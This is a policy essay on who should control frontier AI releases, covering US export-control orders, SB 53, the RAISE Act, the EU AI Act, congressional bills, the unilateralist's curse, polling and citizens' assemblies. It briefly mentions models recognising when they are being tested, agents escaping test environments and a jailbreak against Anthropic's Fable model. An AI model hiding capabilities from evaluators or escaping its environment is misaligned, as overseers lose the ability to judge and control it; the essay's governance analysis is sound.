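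The think tank is right that a request is not entirely voluntary when the government has just shut down a rival's model. In June, Craig McDonogh, a consultant quoted by PPC Land, had anticipated something like this, arguing that voluntary measures tend to become expected, then standard, then mandatory. In September the White House presented outside audits as part of a voluntary accord. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by December a White House body called the SI Force had set a deadline of 31 December for frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors.

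The United States therefore has something close to licensing, but without the usual rules. On 4 August five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain its unpredictable oversight and opaque standards, according to *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's office. A company can't tell in advance what result would delay its model or for how long, and it has no obvious place to appeal.

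### What does current law allow?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models that focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The European Union has gone further with its AI Act, which the table compares with the laws of California and New York.

| Law | What the authority can demand | Can it block or withdraw a model? | Largest fine |
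|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A published safety framework, a report with each new frontier model, incident reports, and summaries of risks from internal use | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Similar documents, and incident reports within 72 hours | No | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, which the European Commission has been able to enforce on general-purpose models since August 2026 | Documents, and access to the model for the Commission's own tests | It does not approve models in advance, but it can have one restricted, withdrawn or recalled | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

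SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. Developers must usually report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. Under the act, the attorney general can seek fines but cannot order a company to withhold a model. California has asked a court for an injunction against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, but a judge will decide that request months after the harm occurred.

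SB 53 gives California little power over a model's release, as an accusation against OpenAI shows. The policy group ARI describes a claim that GPT-5.3-Codex reached the company's "High" level for cybersecurity and that OpenAI released it without some of the safeguards required at that level. OpenAI replied that its framework required them only for models that could also work by themselves for long periods. Even if a court rejected that reading, California could fine the company but could not make it withdraw the model.

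New York came closer to controlling releases. In June 2025, its legislature passed a bill that would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December only after legislators agreed to amendments that removed this prohibition and made the act similar to California's. The final version creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers, but the office cannot block a model's release.

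Under the EU AI Act, developers of the most capable models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. The Commission can evaluate a model itself. Article 93 then lets it "request" that the developer reduce a risk or restrict, withdraw or recall the model, though a developer that ignores such a request can face a fine. At Anthropic's recent revenue rate of $68 billion a year, a fine of 3 percent would be about $2 billion.

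Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code of practice. Those that sign its safety chapter promise to send the Commission a report on each model by the time they release it, and not to proceed if they find the risk unacceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The company still judges the risk first, but the Commission can disagree after seeing the evidence. The Commission can withdraw a model only from the European market.

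The US government has no comparable statute for AI, so it used export controls. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this an escalation and advises companies to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. A company that can check nationality could comply with the next such order and keep serving Americans. Export controls would then not protect against misuse by an American criminal, or against a model that misbehaves on its own.

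### An aviation regulator for AI

An aircraft maker cannot sell a new airliner until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified that the design meets published standards. The agency can also ground an aircraft that is already in service. Shortly before the Fable order, Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposed similar rules for AI. He had previously supported laws that only required transparency, because nobody could yet say precisely which dangers to regulate. He thought Mythos Preview had shown that the dangers were now real. His proposal has five parts:

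- A qualified third party must test every model above a set amount of training computation for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse.
- The government can block or deter the release of a model if the tests indicate an unacceptable risk. It can use this power only for the four dangers, and the law must protect companies from political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.
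- Either a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects can do the testing.
- Developers must protect their models' weights, regularly attack their own defences, and work with the government against major threats.
- Developers must promptly report safety incidents in the four areas.

The second part would have helped Anthropic in June. The proposal also suits the company because it already pays for many of these tests, and smaller rivals may not. But few companies ask the government to take a clear power to stop their most profitable products, as this proposal would have done.

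Aviation regulators know much more about aircraft than AI regulators would know about models. Aviation standards draw on decades of crash investigations, and AI models, unlike aircraft, can learn to recognise when they are being tested. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a similar objection to a federal framework that OpenAI proposed, arguing that its central severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits rely on methods that "do not yet exist". A regulator could start with hacking, where the tests are fairly good, but it would have to rely more on judgement when assessing deception or biological weapons.

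The FAA has failed badly too. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The agency had let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work, and it grounded the aircraft only after regulators in China, Europe and elsewhere had. An AI regulator that borrowed most of its specialists from Anthropic or OpenAI could easily make the same mistake.

### The bills in Congress

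Members of Congress have already proposed mandatory reviews. In 2024 a bipartisan group of senators proposed an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department (Senator Maggie Hassan's office, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*). In 2025 Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed compulsory testing by the Energy Department, with fines of at least $1 million a day for companies that did not comply (Legisletter, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, 2025). Neither bill became law.

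In September 2026, senators from both parties tried to agree on a new AI safety law. They considered letting the commerce secretary require developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). The draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The talks had stalled by 29 September (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

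That day Warner asked the Senate to pass a bill for mandatory reviews, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, by unanimous consent. Any senator can block such a request by objecting. Ted Cruz, a Republican, objected, according to Warner's office (Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The Senate never voted on the bill, so the objection does not show how many senators opposed it.

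An earlier Warner bill, the US Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), would make review mandatory without giving anyone a veto. Developers would have to give the NSA a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. The agency could let operators of power grids and other critical systems test the model against their own software. But the agency's security guidance would be voluntary, so a company that handed over the model on time could release it whatever the agency found.

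A company that skipped the review would have seven days to withdraw the model and hand it over, or face a fine of at least $100,000 a day. Anthropic takes in about $185 million a day, so the minimum fine would be less than a tenth of 1 percent of its revenue.

Three bills that were before Congress or in draft by early December would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to Hashim and colleagues. None would override stronger state laws.

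| Bill | Who tests the model | How the government could stop it | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers | No release without the government's approval | No Republican sponsor |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies, before internal use as well as release | The commerce secretary could block models that seem unacceptably dangerous | Most of it takes effect only after 18 months |
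| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verifiers | The government could block dangerous models | No binding federal safety standards |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest bill. It is the only one with a Republican sponsor. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people, let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve, and require human oversight of AI research. It also covers internal use, so it could apply to a model a company never sells.

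Eighteen months is a long wait, though, given that Anthropic released Mythos Preview, Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 in about seven. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but at first without the standards and inspectors that the rest of the bill provides. The June order showed how badly that can go. A separate bipartisan proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against systems that could cause catastrophic harm (Representative Ted Lieu's office's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026)).

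### Why give the decision to a government?

The people most at risk from a release have usually not agreed to it. If their own country's government makes the decision, they can vote that government out. An election is a crude way to express a view on one model, but they have no comparable influence over Anthropic or OpenAI.

Governments can also make rules that bind every company in their territory. In the earlier example of two companies in a race, each gained 45 by skipping its safety tests, so a larger fine would lead both to test. Neither company could impose that rule on the other. However, a government can only enforce such a rule within its jurisdiction, and it would have to review an open-weight model such as Kimi K2.7 before its developer publishes it.

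Officials may know things a company does not, such as which attackers are trying to use AI and which defences are weak. This is a good reason to consult them about any model that can hack. The Fable case is poor evidence of this advantage, since the warning came from Amazon's researchers and no secret source seems to have contributed. Intelligence is also hard for a company to challenge when it isn't allowed to see the evidence.

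### Do officials know enough?

The US government has cut its cybersecurity workforce substantially. Matthew Ferren of the Council on Foreign Relations, cited by PPC Land, suggests that the June order gave the Treasury a leading role partly because it was one of the few departments that had kept their cybersecurity staff. Vinh Nguyen, also of the council, says it will be hard to decide which models to review. A model that looks harmless may be able to attack computers once someone connects it to other tools. A definition of which models need review that is broad enough to include such models would overwhelm the few people able to test them.

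Governments that lack expertise in AI have a reason to build it, and Britain has shown that this is possible. Its AI Security Institute designs some of the hardest hacking tests in use and has found behaviour that embarrassed the companies. But the institute only advises and does not license models. An agency with a veto would need more staff, because its mistakes could let a dangerous model through or keep a useful one from millions of people.

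### Would it favour large companies?

A review that cost $20 million would take about 0.1 percent of Anthropic's revenue for one quarter, but it could bankrupt a new company. *Fable's Return and Fallout* warns that regulatory capture, in which an industry's biggest firms come to control the rules, could leave only a small number of models able to pass. (Andrew Ng, who founded DeepLearning.AI, sits on Amazon's board, as the article discloses.)

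A high threshold reduces this problem. A company that can afford to train a model at the frontier can probably afford to test it, and Amodei's proposal would exempt models below a set amount of computation. The threshold would need regular revision, because smaller models keep getting better. A high threshold does less to prevent the other kind of capture, in which officials depend on a few companies for information and perhaps for their next jobs. Rules against moving straight from the regulator to a company it has reviewed would help, though they would make it harder to recruit good specialists.

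### How much would a review slow things down?

Companies lose much less from a delay that applies to all of them. If every American developer waits 30 days, they still release in the order they finished. Foreign developers could catch up somewhat, but in October Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind on hacking. Thirty days is about a seventh of that gap, and 90 days is almost half.

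Customers would still have to wait for a useful model, and patients would wait longer for treatments if the model speeds up medical research. The agency could shorten the wait by testing while the company runs its own tests, as METR did with Mythos 5.2. A slow agency would be much worse than a strict one with a deadline, because developers replace their models every few months and a year-long review would often end after the model was obsolete.

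### Can the military be a fair judge?

The NSA would have a conflict of interest if it controlled releases, because it both defends American networks and breaks into foreign ones. The June order lets it examine a model for up to a month before other trusted partners get access. During that time it could find flaws in widely used software and be tempted to keep some secret for its own operations. Companies like Microsoft and volunteers who maintain open-source code would want to fix the same flaws immediately.

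The military is also a customer. In a memorandum of 6 June, the president told national security agencies to adopt AI faster and allowed the government to end contracts with suppliers whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with its policy (Klare, 2026, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*). An agency under those instructions might be lenient with a model it wants, or harsh with a company that refuses its terms. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute warned on 2 June that the NSA director's wide discretion could let the government "weaponize" the review against companies such as Anthropic, O'Brien reports. The Fable order came ten days later, though under export controls rather than the new framework.

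The NSA has knowledge that a civilian agency lacks, so it should help with the tests. A civilian agency should make the decision. If it follows the NSA's advice without showing the company the evidence, it should have to explain why in writing.

### What would published criteria and an appeal fix?

Some of these objections are really about how the US government acted in 2026, and a good statute would meet them. Others would remain.

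| Objection | Would published criteria and an appeal meet it? | What else is necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Political misuse | Largely, because a judge could compare the decision with the criteria and with similar cases | Judges who can act within days and see classified evidence |
| Delay | Partly, because companies could prepare for known tests | A deadline for the agency |
| Capture by large firms | Partly, because outsiders could see whom the rules favour | A high threshold, and limits on moving between the agency and the companies |
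| Lack of expertise | No | Money, staff and better tests |
| Military interests | Only a little, because the agency could still call its reasons secret | A civilian decision-maker |

The criteria should state how much harm is unacceptable and how much a model is allowed to add to what attackers can already do with existing tools. The exact test questions should stay secret, because companies could otherwise train their models to pass them. After the Fable dispute, Anthropic proposed scoring jailbreaks on how much ability they add, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easy they are to use, and how hard they are to discover. Amazon's technique would score low on added ability, if Anthropic's tests were right. A government should not let a company write the scale for judging its own failures, but it could use these four measures as a starting point.

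The procedure might resemble the one in American merger law. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days. If officials do nothing in that time, the merger can go ahead. Officials can extend the wait by demanding more information, but they must persuade a judge to block the deal. An AI agency could follow the same steps for most frontier models. If a developer or an evaluator places a model at the highest level of danger, the agency should have to approve its release explicitly. Otherwise, one overworked official could let it through by missing a deadline.

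The agency would also need an emergency power to switch off models already in use, since an attack can spread within hours. A letter should be enough, provided it names the criterion and describes the evidence, if necessary only to people with security clearance. The order should expire after 14 days unless a judge extends it. Under that rule, the government would have had to defend the Fable 5 order in court by 26 June or let Anthropic turn the model back on.

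## Should the public and other countries have a say?

Voters can remove a government that allows a dangerous model to be released, but only if it is their own. If criminals use an American model to shut down a hospital in Nairobi, the patients there have no vote in American elections and no influence over the company that released the model. According to the all-affected principle, everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it, so those patients should have had a say in the release.

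### The claim of those affected

The idea is at least as old as the legal code of the Roman emperor Justinian, which Fung and Gray quote in *The All-Affected Principle*: "What touches all similarly must be approved by all." Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, explains that the idea appeals to people because they want a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives, and without one they are subject to forces they can hardly control.

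Fung and Gray take an example from a novel in which a billionaire in Texas cools the planet by firing sulphur into the atmosphere. This gives some countries a milder climate and others worse storms. Even if every American approved, the people harmed would live in other countries. Publishing the weights of a dangerous model is similar, since one company decides and the effects reach every country.

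The political scientist Robert Dahl thought this was very likely the best general rule for whom a democracy should include, but he saw that it led to strange conclusions. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that people there should vote in American elections because the results affected them so much.

The all-affected principle is hard to apply to frontier models because they affect nearly everyone. The philosopher Robert Goodin accepts that everyone in the world should have a vote, through representatives, on any decision that might affect them. No such electorate exists, and developers release new models every few months. It is also unclear whether the votes should be equal. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* points out that if people get a say because their interests are at stake, those with more at stake might deserve a bigger say. For example, the manager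 of a power grid has more at stake than most people in the release of a model that can hack.

Under a rival principle, only people whom an authority can coerce get a say. This would leave out the patients in Nairobi, whom neither California nor Anthropic can coerce. Laura Valentini's *Who Should Decide?* (2024) argues that neither principle fits every case.

People can also have weaker forms of influence than a vote. Fung and Gray mention a right to speak before a decision and a duty on decision-makers to review its effects on others. A developer could be required to publish what a release might do to hospitals and utilities abroad, and to answer their objections. The patients in Nairobi still wouldn't control the decision, but others would notice if the company ignored them.

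### The unilateralist's curse

Besides being fairer, involving more people could keep the most optimistic developer from deciding for everyone. Suppose several developers who care only about the common good could each publish the weights of an equally dangerous model. Such a model comes out if just one of them favours release, even if all the others oppose it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

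In their model, each developer's estimate of a release's value is the true value plus a random error. Suppose five developers are each deciding whether to release an AI model, and the release is truly worth −1. Their errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A developer wrongly favours release if its error is greater than 1, which happens about 16 percent of the time. The chance that all five avoid this mistake is 0.84⁵, or about 42 percent. So at least one releases the AI model about 58 percent of the time, even though none of them is reckless or biased.

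A veto has the opposite problem. If the release is truly worth +1 and all five must agree, there is a 58 percent chance that at least one of them wrongly blocks it. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can stop a resolution. The same assumptions give these chances of a mistake under different rules:

| Rule | Releases a model worth −1 | Blocks a model worth +1 |
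|---|---|---|
| One developer decides alone | 16% | 16% |
| Any one of five can release | 58% | 0.01% |
| A majority of five decides | 3% | 3% |
| All five must agree | 0.01% | 58% |
| Five follow the average of their estimates | 1% | 1% |

Bostrom and colleagues suggest three kinds of remedy. The first is for developers to share their evidence and reasoning, as Connor Leahy did with OpenAI before he dropped his plan to publish a copy of GPT-2. This doesn't always work, because well-informed people still disagree and sharing the details may itself be dangerous.

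A developer can also allow for the likelihood that it is the most optimistic one. With four developers, under certain assumptions about how often releases are good, each should release a model only if it estimates the value at more than 1. This reduces the chance that any of them releases a model worth −1 from 50 percent to 9 percent, while leaving a 94 percent chance that at least one releases a model worth +1.

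Finally, developers can keep their own opinions but let the group decide. They can follow existing laws, hold a majority vote or, if they can't hold one, act on their best guess of how it would go. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines.

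Unlike the five developers in the mathematical model, real AI developers use similar tests and hire from the same small group of people, so they tend to make the same mistakes. That makes an outlier less likely, but it also makes a vote among them less useful. Real developers also profit from releases. If this adds 0.5 to each of the five developers' estimates of a release's value, at least one releases the AI model worth −1 in 84 percent of cases, and a majority votes to release it in 17 percent of cases instead of 3.

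A vote therefore needs to include people who don't build models. Bostrom and colleagues give another reason to include them. Some people who could have built a dangerous technology didn't because they thought it was a bad idea, so a vote among only those who can release it leaves out many of its opponents.

The main objection is that progress often depends on people who defy the majority. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents on the Vietnam War, though most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against doing so. The forum essay *The Unilateralist's “Curse” Is Mostly Good* defends this kind of independence. Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that a wider vote might have supported Ellsberg. His case also differs from a model release because he told the public what its government was hiding,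 while a developer that publishes a dangerous model's weights exposes the public to a new risk.

### What do people want?

Surveys in 2025 and 2026 asked Americans who should be in charge of advanced AI, though few asked directly about releases. The table covers *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* from the research organisation RAND (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026), Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) and Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026).

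| Survey | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sargent and colleagues | 2,000 adults, March–April 2025 | As AI becomes more capable, "who would you trust most to manage and operate" it? | "None of the above" was the most common answer; of those who named a body, more than half chose a multinational or public-private partnership |
| Bryson Gillette | 2,000 adults, September–October 2025 | Who should determine "whether and how to develop advanced AI"? | Scientific organisations and national regulators came ahead of technology companies |
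| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters, 10–11 June 2026 | Should government review of the most capable models be required or voluntary? | Required 65%, voluntary 22% |
| Verasight | 1,690 adults, 18–19 June 2026 | Who should generally have the final say in safety disputes between the government and AI companies? | Government 49%, companies 15%, not sure 35% |

Few people want companies to decide alone. The AI Policy Institute and the Future of Life Institute, which published Bryson Gillette's survey, both campaign for stronger rules, but Verasight's result is similar. It hardly varies by party, with 53 percent of Democrats and 52 percent of Republicans saying the government should have the final say.

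The size of the majority depends heavily on the wording. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, support for federal oversight ranged from 59 to 78 percent across eight versions of the question. Verasight found that 81 percent would let the government block a model "if it is found to pose a risk". This figure is probably too high, because the results include no "not sure" answer and the question leaves out how large the risk must be and who must find it.

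People are also less sure about actual cases than about principles. In its survey a week after the government's order against Fable 5, Verasight asked whom people trusted more to determine whether the model was safe. Thirty percent chose the government, 14 percent chose Anthropic, and 56 percent said they didn't know enough about the dispute to have an opinion.

People also disagree about who should regulate AI. In *Voters say go slow on AI development*, Balara (2025) reports that eight in ten registered voters wanted a careful approach but were divided about who should be in charge. Confidence in the government may also depend on who runs it. By February 2026, Democrats had become more sceptical than Republicans that the government could regulate AI, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). Sargent and colleagues treat "none of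 the above" as having no opinion, but some people who chose that answer may have distrusted every institution on the list.

AI is not yet a priority for most voters either. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a September poll of 1,502 registered voters, in which voters from both parties thought the public should decide AI's future but ranked AI last of 13 issues. The poll was for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a former congressional candidate whom the AI industry had opposed. One model's release is therefore unlikely to decide an election.

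### Citizens' assemblies and public input

A citizens' assembly is a small group of people, usually chosen by lottery to resemble the population, who hear evidence and discuss it before making recommendations. Its members learn much more about a subject than people who answer a poll. *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* argues that assemblies are very good at deciding what a society values and how much risk it will accept, but are not suited to diagnosing an urgent technical incident.

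In November 2025 an assembly of 40 citizens in French-speaking Switzerland produced 20 proposals on AI, according to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). No company is publicly known to have changed a release because of them. France's climate assembly of 2019 and 2020 had much more official support, but President Macron's government rejected or weakened many of its proposals, even though he had promised to pass them on unfiltered. A government should therefore promise in advance to answer each recommendation in writing.

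AI companies have run their own exercises in public input. In 2023 OpenAI funded ten experiments, including one by Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues. Their paper, *Recursive Public* (2023), addressed who should make decisions about AI and how. Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic later added one of these principles, on disability rights, to those it used for Claude 3. In 2025 OpenAI changed parts of its rules for model behaviour after surveying more than 1,000 people in several countries. These exercises influenced how models behave rather than whether companies release them.

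*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), an essay written with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, proposes a global assembly independent of companies and governments. It compares the AI race to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but each can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. They all prefer the stag, so they will stay if they trust one another. The essay argues that outside evaluators could check whether everyone is keeping to the agreed pace, and that a global assembly could be a witness that all sides believe.

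This would work only if each company and country prefers a shared slowdown to being ahead. In the earlier two-company example, a company earned more by skipping its safety tests even when it was certain its rival would run them, so trust can't solve that problem, though penalties can. An assembly could still help by showing governments that their citizens would accept a slower pace.

### What can other countries do?

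Outside the United States, Britain has the most experience testing American models. But its AI Security Institute depends on the companies for access to models before release, and it can't block a release, even in Britain. The European Commission can have a model withdrawn from the European market, but this does little to protect a European hospital from an attacker who uses the model elsewhere.

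Some foreign organisations could use Mythos-class models to defend themselves, but Anthropic's June expansion of Project Glasswing reached only 15 countries. A company that offers such a model to foreign governments must judge whether each one will use it to protect its networks or to spy on its opponents. Elected governments could make that judgement more legitimately than a company could, by agreeing on published criteria.

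Foreign users can lose access to a model overnight, as they did under the June order. Americans lost access too, but some American companies and agencies got Mythos 5 back while foreigners were still barred. A bank in Tokyo that relied on the model to find flaws had no vote on the order and no obvious way to appeal it. Other countries therefore need a say in withdrawals as well as releases.

Governments can cooperate on testing without giving up control. In 2024 nine countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Kenya, formed a network of AI safety institutes with the European Union. China did not join. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November by the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, had Chinese and British leaders and contributors from companies such as Huawei and Alibaba Cloud. It found that fewer than 30 percent of the 24 countries it assessed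 had stable arrangements for sharing reports of incidents and near misses. It recommends tests whose results countries can compare, joint checks on safety commitments, and a coordinated response to incidents. The report doesn't represent any government's position or cover military AI.

The American and Chinese governments both signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in 2023 that recognised the dangers of frontier AI. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither agreement lets one country inspect or delay the other's models.

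Rivals have accepted inspections before. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. Models are harder to inspect than missile sites, because a copy of the weights fits on a few drives and an inspector might learn how to build a better model. Sharing incident reports would be an easier start, since a warning about agents escaping from a test environment would be as useful in China as in the United States.

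Other countries should be able to test a model and object to its release, and the government that approves the release should have to respond to their objections. But they should not each have a veto. If 15 governments could each block a release, and each made errors like those of the five developers, then more than 90 percent of the time at least one would block a model worth +1. Some would also use their veto to protect their own companies.

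### Who should do what?

Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that the abilities to build, check and stop a model belong to different parties, with nothing to connect them. Comparing the four groups on four criteria shows why none of them should make the whole decision.

| | Knowledge | Independence from gain | Accountability to those affected | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Know the model best, but not everyone it might harm | Low, since they earn money from releases | Low, mostly through courts and customers | Hours to withdraw a hosted model |
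| Governments | Know about attackers; often short of AI specialists | Mixed, since they may want the model themselves | To their own voters, but not to foreigners | Hours for an emergency order, years for a law |
| Outside experts | High, if the company gives them access | Mixed, depending on who pays them | Low, since nobody elects them | Days to months |
| The public | Low on technical details, high on what people value | Fairly high, though some own shares or fear for their jobs | High within the group that takes part | Months for an assembly |

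Companies know the most about their models, but Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, warns of "authority without consequence", in which a developer controls decisions that mostly affect others. Wang accepts strong controls on a model before release, but thinks the organisation that uses it should decide which particular actions it may take. By that reasoning, a hospital should decide whether a model may change its patients' records.

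The public is best placed to say how much risk is acceptable, because this depends on what people value. Experts should then measure the risk. The two tasks are easy to confuse. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) reports that a majority of the national security experts it surveyed put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above what they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. Their expertise is a reason to give extra weight to their estimate of the risk, but their tolerance for it should count no more than anyone else's.

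Suppose an assembly decides that no release may add more than 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a $50 billion cyberattack. Evaluators test a model and are 90 percent sure that it would add between 0.05 and 0.4 points. The limit falls inside that range, so the assembly also has to say how sure the experts must be that a model meets the limit. If it required 95 percent certainty, the regulator would have to refuse this release, or allow a restricted one if the evaluators found that its risk was low enough.

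The assembly could meet every year or two, since people's values change much more slowly than models do. The evaluators would apply the assembly's limit to each new model, and the government would enforce the result and handle emergencies. The company could be more cautious than the limit required. If several countries held assemblies and one set a much stricter limit than the others, that country's government would have good grounds to object to a release and ask for a written answer.
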